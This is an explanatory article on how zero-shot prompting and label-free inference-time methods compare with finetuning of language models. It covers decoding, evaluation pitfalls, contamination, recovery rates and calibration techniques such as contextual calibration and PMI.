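# Zero-shot use of pretrained language models compared with finetuning

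## Zero-shot use, inference-time methods and finetuning

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People can apply it to a particular task, such as sorting complaints or solving equations, by describing the task in words and running the model as it is (zero-shot use) or by training it further on that task (finetuning). Finetuning has usually given better results, but it has also usually needed labels, which are correct answers that somebody supplies. For many tasks nobody has labels or can afford them, so researchers have looked for ways to improve a model's answers without them. Some of these methods change only how people run the model, while others retrain it on its own output. Their practical value depends on how much of the benefit of ordinary finetuning they deliver.

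### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get an answer, a program draws one token, appends it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

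p(y | prompt, x; weights) = p(y₁ | prompt, x; weights) × p(y₂ | prompt, x, y₁; weights) × …

Here x is the input, such as a complaint or an equation. The prompt is the text around x that describes the task, and the weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that training has set.

A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time, though not always the answer that is most probable as a whole. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature, T. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at T = 1 and become about 0.78,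 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperatures above one flatten the distribution and give more varied, more erratic text.

A sampled answer may be right on one draw and wrong on the next, so researchers report two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured both for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems that came with tests. They drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

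pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the 200 all fail. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

Part of that gap comes from problems that the model rarely solves, such as an example in Chen and colleagues' paper that Codex solves in about one of every 200 samples. A hundred samples include at least one correct solution about 39% of the time, but someone still has to identify it. Chen and colleagues found that a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests selected the answer from 100 samples, and 44.5% when they took the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. A user without tests or an answer key therefore can't count on achieving a high pass@k in practice. The best temperature also depends on k. For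 one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, where more variety helps.

### The prompt, the draw and the weights

A language model assigns an output y the probability p(y | prompt, x; weights), where x is the input. For a given x, a user can change the prompt, the way y is sampled, or the weights. Methods that change only the prompt or the sampling are called inference-time methods, and methods that change the weights are called finetuning.

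The best-known change to the prompt is few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before the real input. How well a model does with only a description of the task depends a good deal on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes its mistakes hard to interpret. For example, a textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of why the answer is wrong. A base model that continues a question this way has done what it was trained to do.

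An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The objective is still next-token prediction, but special markers separate the user's words from the reply, and only the reply's tokens count towards the training loss. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. After this training, the most likely continuation of a question is an attempt to answer it.

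Finetuning involves two separate choices, which weights to train and what training signal to use. Supervised finetuning uses pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct output, and adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log p(y | x; weights) over the pairs. Full finetuning can change every weight, so each new task produces a new copy of the whole network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adapters, which train far fewer weights. They freeze a pretrained weight matrix W₀, for example of size d × d, and train two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model's exact behaviour. With d = 12,288, the width of the GPT-3 model discussed below, and r = 4, the adapter has about 98,000 trainable numbers, compared with 151 million in the full matrix. The file that Hu and colleagues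 had to store for each GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Earlier comparisons found that LoRA matched or outperformed full finetuning, but later results are more mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an average LoRA deficit of 1.96 points across more than 100 tasks on one older model, and wider gaps on code and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), even adapters of minimal rank have matched full finetuning.

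In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a model samples answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that pass more probable. The program may compare a final number with an answer key or run code against a test suite. Nobody has to write out full solutions, but an answer key is still a set of labels because it supplies correct answers from outside the model. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective as the average reward, where each reward is one or zero, minus a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift away from those of a reference model. GRPO, the common algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with scores above zero more probable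 and those with scores below zero less probable. This removes the need for the second network that earlier algorithms trained to estimate an answer's expected reward.

### What "zero-shot" has meant

The term "zero-shot" can mean that the prompt contains no worked examples, that the model has had no training on the task, or that nobody used labels anywhere. A result can be zero-shot in one sense but not another.

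Some earlier work had used "zero-shot transfer" for any case where the weights stayed fixed, even if the prompt contained demonstrations. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's 175-billion-weight base model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used "zero-shot" only for prompts without demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. The last score was state of the art, even compared with finetuned models that answered without looking up documents. On most other tasks finetuned models scored higher, and GPT-3 did poorly at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues did not finetune GPT-3, so their paper could not show how much finetuning would have improved it.

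A year later, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) published *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, in which "zero-shot" means without training on the particular task. They finetuned a base model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets, which they had rewritten as plain instructions and sorted into twelve kinds of task. To test the resulting model, FLAN, on one kind of task, they left that entire kind out of the finetuning. FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. When they trained on the same data without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so the gain did not come from the extra data alone. FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

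*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported much the same from a far smaller model. Its T0, with 11 billion weights, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task left out of its training. Instruction tuning harmed FLAN-style models of 8 billion weights and below on unseen tasks, but the T0 team saw gains at 3 billion. The team suspected that its different pretraining and more varied prompts explained the difference, but did not settle the question.

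FLAN's 20 out of 25 also depended on labels, because Wei and colleagues used the instruction wording that scored best on labelled development examples for each dataset. The T0 team instead reported the median score over all prompts and, following earlier work, called the stricter standard of not selecting prompts with labels "true" zero-shot. The choice of prompt can determine the result. When the team ran GPT-3 on one inference dataset with ten prompts, the prompt from the original GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53%, roughly chance.

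"No training on the task" is also ambiguous, because nobody fully controls what pretraining text contains. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* points to websites of trivia questions and answers, which amount to supervised training data for question answering. Pretraining text can also include a benchmark's test questions. It is clearest to reserve "zero-shot" for running a model on a task from a description alone, with no worked examples and no deliberate training on that task, and to use "label-free" when neither the prompt nor the training supplies correct answers from an outside source.

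### Sorting the methods

With those terms fixed, two questions sort the main methods: do the weights change, and does anyone supply labels?

| | No labels used | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights unchanged** | Zero-shot prompting; majority voting; power sampling | Few-shot prompting; choosing a prompt by its score on labelled examples |
| **Weights changed** | Training on pseudo-labels; test-time training on unlabelled inputs | Supervised finetuning; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |

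Majority voting samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. Power sampling draws whole answers with probability proportional to the model's probability raised to a power above one, which favours answers that were already likely. A pseudo-label is a model-generated answer that the developer treats as correct. Test-time training updates the model's weights using the same inputs it has to answer.

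Few-shot prompting is in the right-hand column because its examples include answers. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues that a base model with unlimited context and computing power, prompted with the entire finetuning dataset, can match the finetuned model's output probabilities as closely as desired. Because that prompt contains the labels, the result doesn't cover zero-shot use. The proof also assumes that the base model can carry out any computation. A transformer, the standard design for these networks, can do so with suitably chosen weights, but not necessarily with the weights that pretraining produced.

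### Most models arrive finetuned

The table counts only what happens after the user obtains a model, and by then the developer has usually done a lot of finetuning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers of MiMo-V2.6-Pro spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning after a short stage of supervised finetuning, and that the model's score on the DeepSWE coding benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this training. Someone who gives this model only a description of a new task is using it zero-shot, but still draws on all of that training.

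Using a base model only partly separates zero-shot performance from the effects of finetuning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3 7B on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, using checkpoints its developers had released from each training stage. The model solved 0.1% of the problems after general pretraining and 35.7% after mid-training, a later stretch of pretraining on selected data that here included written-out reasoning. The finished base model solved 51.2%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 84.9%. Most of the gain up to 51.2% came from material that a few years earlier would have been used in finetuning. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) goes further by adding records of coding agents at work to mid-training, and its developers plan to move reasoning and chat data there as well. Some models, including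 Qwen3.8-27B, are released without a base version. Comparisons of zero-shot use with finetuning therefore tend to compare a model that has had less training with one that has had more.

What the extra training contributes can be surprisingly small. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split each answer into its opening tokens c and the continuation y:

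p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

One experiment left the weights of the OLMo-3 base model unchanged and forced every answer to begin with the same two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", which were chosen without using any reference answers. Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. (Kou and colleagues report higher figures for the base and trained models, presumably because they prompted and sampled differently.) On this benchmark, much of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to have come from learning to start answers in the right way. The base model could already solve the problems from there, because mid-training had taught it the skill or at least made the skill reachable.

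A model may already have the ability a task requires, or someone may have to add it. Researchers call it elicitation when a procedure gets a model to show an ability it already has. If the ability is there, some prompt or sampling method should bring it out, and labels may be convenient but unnecessary. If it is missing, resampling will not supply it, and the information has to come from somewhere else. Many cases fall in between, such as a program that Codex gets right once in 200 tries.

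## Measuring the gap between a prompted model and a finetuned one

To judge whether prompting or sampling can replace finetuning on a task, an evaluator compares the scores of the starting model, the same model with a label-free method, and the finetuned model. These scores often differ by only a few points. Small choices in how the evaluator runs and grades a model can shift a score by more than that, so much of the work is making the three scores comparable.

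### Keeping the conditions equal

All three scores should start from the same checkpoint, meaning one exact set of weights, and use the same prompt format. Some formats put a base model at a disadvantage. A chat template, for example, adds the special markers used in instruction tuning, which a base model may have rarely seen in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official template made the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B much worse at MATH-500. Reinforcement learning then seemed to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B a great deal, but much of the gain only restored the accuracy it had without the template. An evaluator can catch this by running every model with and without the template and reporting both scores.

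Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most of them reported too low a score for the starting model. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in other evaluations. They suspect that answer formats, answer parsing, sampling temperatures and output limits lowered the starting models' scores. However, they compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under a better setup.

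A program called an answer extractor usually finds the answer in a model's response and compares it with the answer key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its successor, trained by reinforcement learning, puts the letter B in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. Both are right, but an extractor that searches only for boxes marks the first one wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with such an extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that accepted a stated answer in either form.

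Lyu repeated the exercise for four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics used in training. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 with Lyu's own, so 82% of the gain came from a change of format. The share was 77% when language models read the responses instead, without seeing the answer key, so the result does not depend on Lyu's program. The share varies between models, however, and almost none of the gain came from format in a pair with 32 billion weights, whose base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers do not use them for, so the percentages cannot be applied to published gains. An evaluator can easily run the same check by saving the outputs and scoring them again with a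 second extractor.

An output limit can also hide answers, since a response may be cut off before it reaches its final answer. One of Lyu's base models, with 1.5 billion weights, reached the 2,048-token limit on almost every question. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions on which a model gave no usable answer. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 63 for a model of the same family and size trained by reinforcement learning. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracies were 17.4% and 17.1%. A plain percentage correct would credit the second model for its extra correct guesses without penalizing the wrong ones.

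The comparison should also account for computation. According to Tu and colleagues, papers often give a trained model many attempts at each problem but the base model only one or five. Even when both get the same number of attempts, one may use more computation by writing longer responses. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used the same prompt, grader and 8,192-token limit for every method, but their reinforcement-trained model averaged 6,504 tokens per response, twice the base model's 3,248. A fair comparison counts the tokens each model generates and, for any method that involves training, adds the computation used in training, divided by the number of inputs the model will serve.

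### How large a test set to label

A label-free method runs without labels, but nobody can find out whether it works without some. A model's confidence, or the agreement among its samples, only shows how consistent its answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. A few hundred labelled inputs are enough for a rough measurement. If a model gets a share p of n randomly chosen items right, the standard error of its score is

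√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 200 items, one standard error is 2.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items. Some popular benchmarks have far fewer items. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 7.3 points. When Tu and colleagues ran one model under standardised conditions, its AIME 2024 score differed from the published one by 7.87 points, or between two and three problems.

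Two methods tested on the same items can be compared more precisely than their separate errors suggest, because many items come out the same under both. Let b be the number of items that only the new method gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right. The gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that accuracy on 200 items rises from 50% to 62%, with 40 items changing from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. The gain is 12 points with a standard error of 3.6 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 4.9. If either method samples its answers, some of these items will have changed by chance, and the evaluator should run each method several times to see how many.

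### Corrected answers and broken ones

A small net gain can hide many changed answers. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) tested five methods that insert text into a prompt after one sentence of the passage accompanying the question. The inserted text was blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the model itself, or an explanation by a larger model. None of the methods uses labels. They were tested on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion weights and on three datasets, which cover medical questions (MedQA), fact-checking, and questions on law, history and medicine from the MMLU benchmark.

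A method's new accuracy equals the old accuracy plus the share of answers it corrects, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. Blank space corrected 3.2% of OLMo-3 7B's answers to the medical questions and changed 3.0% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 40.6% to 40.8%. On MMLU, the larger model's explanations changed 19.1% of OLMo-3 7B's answers but changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

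Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether such changes lean towards the correct answer. Resampling noise was not an issue, because they always took the option with the highest probability, so a rerun would have given the same answers. For each question they computed a margin:

m = log p(correct option) − log p(most probable wrong option)

The model is right when m is positive, and inserting text changes m by some amount Δ. Each of 1,000 random runs kept the size of every Δ, gave each one a random sign, and recounted the corrected and broken answers. A method passed if the number of answers it corrected was above the 95% interval from these runs and the number it broke was not above the corresponding interval.

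Of the 105 combinations of method, model and dataset, 24 passed. The larger model's explanations passed in 8 of 21 cases, self-explanations in 6, blank space and repetition in 4 each, and paraphrases in 2. Adding information therefore passed more often than adding only computation, but even the best method failed in most cases.

The random runs also show that an undirected change can raise a score. When a weak model has more wrong answers than right ones close to the dividing line, shifting them all at random corrects more answers than it breaks. For the smallest model with blank space on the medical questions, random signs corrected 9.0% of answers and broke 7.3%, a reproducible gain of 1.7 points.

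A method that fails the test can still be useful. The larger model's explanations raised Gemma 3 4B from 45.7% to 55.0% on the medical questions, correcting 14.1% of answers and turning 4.7% from right to wrong. They failed the test because random signs would have turned only about 3.5% wrong. The nine-point gain is enough for someone who cares only about the total, but someone who must not lose right answers has a reason to hesitate. The experiments covered only questions with fixed options and left out models that reason at length before answering.

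### The recovery rate

The usual way to express how close a method comes to finetuning is the recovery rate, the share of finetuning's gain that the method obtains:

recovery rate = (method − base) / (finetuned − base)

If the base model scores 50%, the method 62% and the finetuned model 66%, the rate is 12/16, or 75%. The same formula can give very different impressions when one of the scores changes:

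| Base | Method | Finetuned | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 66 | 75% |
| 58 | 62 | 66 | 50% |
| 80 | 82 | 83 | 67% |
| 80 | 78 | 79 | 200% |

In the second row, a better prompt raises the base score to 58 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The method now recovers half of the gain from finetuning instead of three quarters, although its answers are no worse. When a label-free method scores below the finetuned model, an unfairly low base score makes the method look closer to finetuning than it is.

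The recovery rate in the third row means very little. With 200 test items, three more or fewer correct answers would move the method's score by 1.5 points and put the rate anywhere from 17% to 117%. In the first row, the same change moves the rate only between 66% and 84%. The rate in the last row is meaningless because finetuning made the model slightly worse and the method made it even worse, so the two minus signs cancel. If finetuning gains nothing, the formula divides by zero.

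A recovery rate should be reported with the three raw scores and a confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues computed intervals with a bootstrap, recalculating the rate on thousands of random samples of the test problems drawn with replacement. On 120 AIME problems, where training raised accuracy by 9 points, one of their methods had a recovery rate of 90.5% with a 95% interval from 77.0% to 108.6%, so the method could be missing almost a quarter of the gain or slightly beating finetuning. When the gain is only a few points, it is better to report the difference in accuracy than the ratio.

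### Labels that enter through the settings

A method depends on labels if researchers choose its prompt by its score on labelled examples, as the FLAN team did, even if the method uses no labels in its prompt or training. The same is true if they choose the temperature, number of samples or stopping point for training this way.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much this help had improved results. They tested nine models, from one with 82 million weights to the full-size GPT-3, on a benchmark of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each kind of fact, they had about a dozen prompts and gave the selection procedure only five labelled examples. One procedure, cross-validation, hides each example in turn, measures how well the model predicts it from the other four, and picks the prompt with the lowest average error. Another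 has the model predict each example from the ones before it.

Prompts chosen using five labelled examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, as judged on a larger labelled set. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. Selection also carried a roughly 27% chance of choosing a prompt that scored about 13% below the average one. Five labels were too few to choose a prompt reliably, so earlier few-shot results that used large labelled sets for this purpose had overstated what a handful of examples could do. A user with no labels will probably get a score closer to the average prompt's than to the best one's.

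Perez and colleagues draw a rule from this that applies equally to label-free methods. If a developer used 1,000 labels to choose a prompt, the fair comparison is with a model finetuned on those 1,000 labels. The developer also can't use the same labels to get an unbiased score for the chosen prompt. If ten prompts are all 80% accurate and a developer tests each on its own 200 items, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, by luck. Testing them on the same 200 items reduces this effect, since prompts tend to fail on the same questions, but does not remove it. The developer therefore needs a second set of labelled items that wasn't used to choose the prompt. The finetuned model also needs a separate test set, because choosing among its checkpoints by test score inflates its result too.

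### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, often with their answers, were in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark to the pretraining text of small models, with 34 to 344 million weights. The models improved on those problems, but their scores fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so all of the gain at this scale came from memorisation. Larger models might have generalised more.

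Many results on label-free methods use Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested whether the models' training data included these problems by giving the models only the first part of each one. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about which roots of 2²⁴ are whole numbers, and answered it correctly. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and got the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

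A strong mathematical model might be good at guessing how problems continue, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test on LiveMathBench, a set published in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models. Neither model completed any of the problems exactly. The contamination of MATH-500 is therefore about as well established as it can be without access to the training data. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed fewer MATH-500 problems, 21.2%, so the extent of contamination varies even within the Qwen2.5 family.

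*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but no sign of it for LLaMA and OLMo models. Researchers had found that even training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. It is less certain how much of that gain contamination explains, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists it as one of three competing explanations that remain unresolved.

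Recalled answers can distort a comparison between prompting and finetuning because they are unusually easy to elicit. A prompt or sampling rule that only steers the model towards its most familiar text will seem to reveal mathematical skill, and its recovery rate will be higher than it would be on new problems. A result obtained only with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 should be repeated on problems written after the model's release, preferably with a second model family.

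### Practice on the test task

A model can also have an advantage without having seen a single test question, because its developer gave it practice on questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They tested 56 base models on MMLU, which covers knowledge in multiple-choice form, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

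A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is one for models trained after November 2023 and zero for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then finetuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models had gained far more from the finetuning, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points. The researchers also finetuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. The finetuned models had an advantage much like that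 of the newer models, and it disappeared when both groups were finetuned further.

The newer models' lead came mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more, and memorised test questions do not explain it well. On ARC-Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the evaluator scored each full answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed lettered options. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut their lead from about 7 points to less than one.

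A small gap between prompting and finetuning may only mean that the developer had already done the finetuning. An older model could show a 20-point gap on the same task with the same prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend finetuning all models on the same task data before ranking them, which makes sense for choosing a model to adapt. Someone who wants to know how well a model will do with only a prompt also needs its score from before that finetuning. The gap between the two scores may differ from model to model.

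### Zero-shot scores as lower bounds

If the test is clean and the score is clearly above guessing, a zero-shot result shows that the model can do at least that well. A low score is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because another prompt or some training might raise it. For example, the Pythia models, an older family trained mainly on curated text, all scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, even with worked examples in the prompt, so the larger models seemed no better than the smaller ones. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetuned them, their scores rose with computing power along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

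It is harder to tell whether the models already had the ability before finetuning. On MMLU they probably largely did, since they lacked practice with multiple choice more than they lacked knowledge. For GSM8K, they may well have learned something new from the hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raises the same difficulty for probing in general, since a good result may come from what the model knew or from something the probe supplied.

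Safety evaluators, who test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, often don't need to settle that question. They need to know what a determined user could get out of the model, and anyone who can download the weights can also finetune them. A prompt-only test could miss an ability that a little training would make available, and a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score low even if it could carry them out.

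For its August 2025 study of the worst-case risks of releasing open-weight models, OpenAI finetuned gpt-oss before release to make it as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with other models. The finetuned versions still fell short of o3, which OpenAI already offered without releasing its weights, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Finetuning gives a higher and more realistic estimate of what a model can do than prompting does, but the estimate is still a lower bound, because someone with better data, more computing power or a later training method might get further. Developers also cannot recall weights after publishing them.

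## Writing and scoring a zero-shot prompt

The simplest label-free method uses one prompt and takes one answer. Even with this method, the wording of the prompt and the way the user extracts the answer can change accuracy by tens of percentage points with the same model weights.

### Choosing a label by its probability

When the possible answers form a short list, a program can score them without generating any text. For example, the prompt might contain a film review followed by "Sentiment:". The program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. The method's weakness is that these probabilities depend on the label words as well as the review.

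Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured the bias by replacing the review with the string "N/A", which says nothing about any film. GPT-3 should have split its probability evenly between the labels, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%. (That prompt also contained two worked examples, one of each kind, but the method works the same way without them.) Suppose that a real review then gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". At face value the answer is "Positive". But the review has lowered the probability of "Positive" from 61.8% to 55%, so it counts as evidence for "Negative". Contextual calibration, the correction Zhao and colleagues proposed, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

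Positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89

Negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

The answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, this amounts to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's zero-shot accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news stories into four topics, and from 22.0% to 59.7% on sorting encyclopaedia entries into fourteen classes. Before the correction, the model predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on the second task, although the classes were equally common. Accuracy on one inference dataset stayed at 57.8%.

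The procedure uses no labels, but Zhao and colleagues used some to choose its empty inputs. They averaged over three ("N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string) because this combination scored best on the news dataset. The choice of inputs mattered less than whether they calibrated at all. On that dataset, every empty input they tried, including strings of random letters, scored between 57.3% and 66.5%, compared with 48.5% without calibration.

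### When a correct answer has many wordings

Multiple-choice questions with free-text options have a related problem, because a language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, not just the listed options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" isn't an option, but it takes much of the probability that could have gone to "Whirlpool bath". A common phrase such as "Cup" can then score higher despite being a worse answer.

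Their correction, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the probability of an option y:

score(y) = log p(y | question) − log p(y | domain text)

The domain text is a short string that sets up the type of answer without the question, such as "? the answer is:". Suppose "Cup" has probability 0.002 after the question and 0.004 after the domain text, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.0001 and 0.000002. After the question, "Cup" is twenty times as probable as "Whirlpool bath". But PMI ranks answers by the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is 0.5 for "Cup" and 50 for "Whirlpool bath", so it picks "Whirlpool bath". Contextual calibration also divides by a probability from an uninformative prompt, so the two methods differ mainly in their reference text.

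With the largest GPT-3, PMI had the best or joint best score on 10 of 16 zero-shot test sets. It raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, PMI scored 53.5%, compared with 57.6% for plain probability and 77.2% for average log-probability per token. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange even without the passage, so an ending's probability on its own helps identify the right answer, and PMI removes that information.

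Competition between wordings may not explain all of PMI's gain. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option and no wordings competed. With a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3, plain probability scored 76.8% on the reversed questions, close to PMI's 77.0% on the originals. But with the largest model, plain probability scored 83.6% on the reversed questions, below both PMI (89.2%) and plain probability (85.2%) on the originals. Awkward phrasing in the reversed questions may account for some of the lower score.

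### Whether current models need these corrections

Newer models still have the bias, and the original corrections often fail to fix it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tests zero-shot prompts on eight datasets whose labels include multi-token phrases, such as "card delivery estimate". The table shows the average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances false alarms against misses and gives each class equal weight.

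| Scoring rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 30.6 | 30.2 | 32.0 |
| Average over the label's tokens | 24.9 | 33.5 | 30.8 |
| Contextual calibration | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Normalised contextual calibration | 46.7 | 44.1 | 47.6 |

Plain probability favours short labels because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Averaging over tokens favours labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance", where "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". Contextual calibration divides by the label's probability for an empty input, which is tiny for a long label, so it inflates that label's score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to a list of sentiment labels, and contextual calibration gave it 99% for a glowing product review. Their normalised version takes the geometric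 mean of the label's token probabilities before dividing by the empty-input value, and it correctly chose "very positive".

These prompts did not list the possible labels, which probably made the bias worse. When worked examples in the prompt already showed every label, normalised calibration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on news topics from 83.8 to 78.0. A user should therefore list the labels first, and consider a correction only if the predictions still look skewed towards some labels.

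An extreme case is label collapse, in which a model gives the same label to almost every input. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found it in all five models they tested, which had 8 to 9 billion weights and included Llama 3 and Qwen3.5. The prompts contained worked examples, but the models usually collapsed towards labels they already favoured without any examples. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 collapsed cases and PMI repaired 4. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average score over a batch of unlabelled inputs, restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36.

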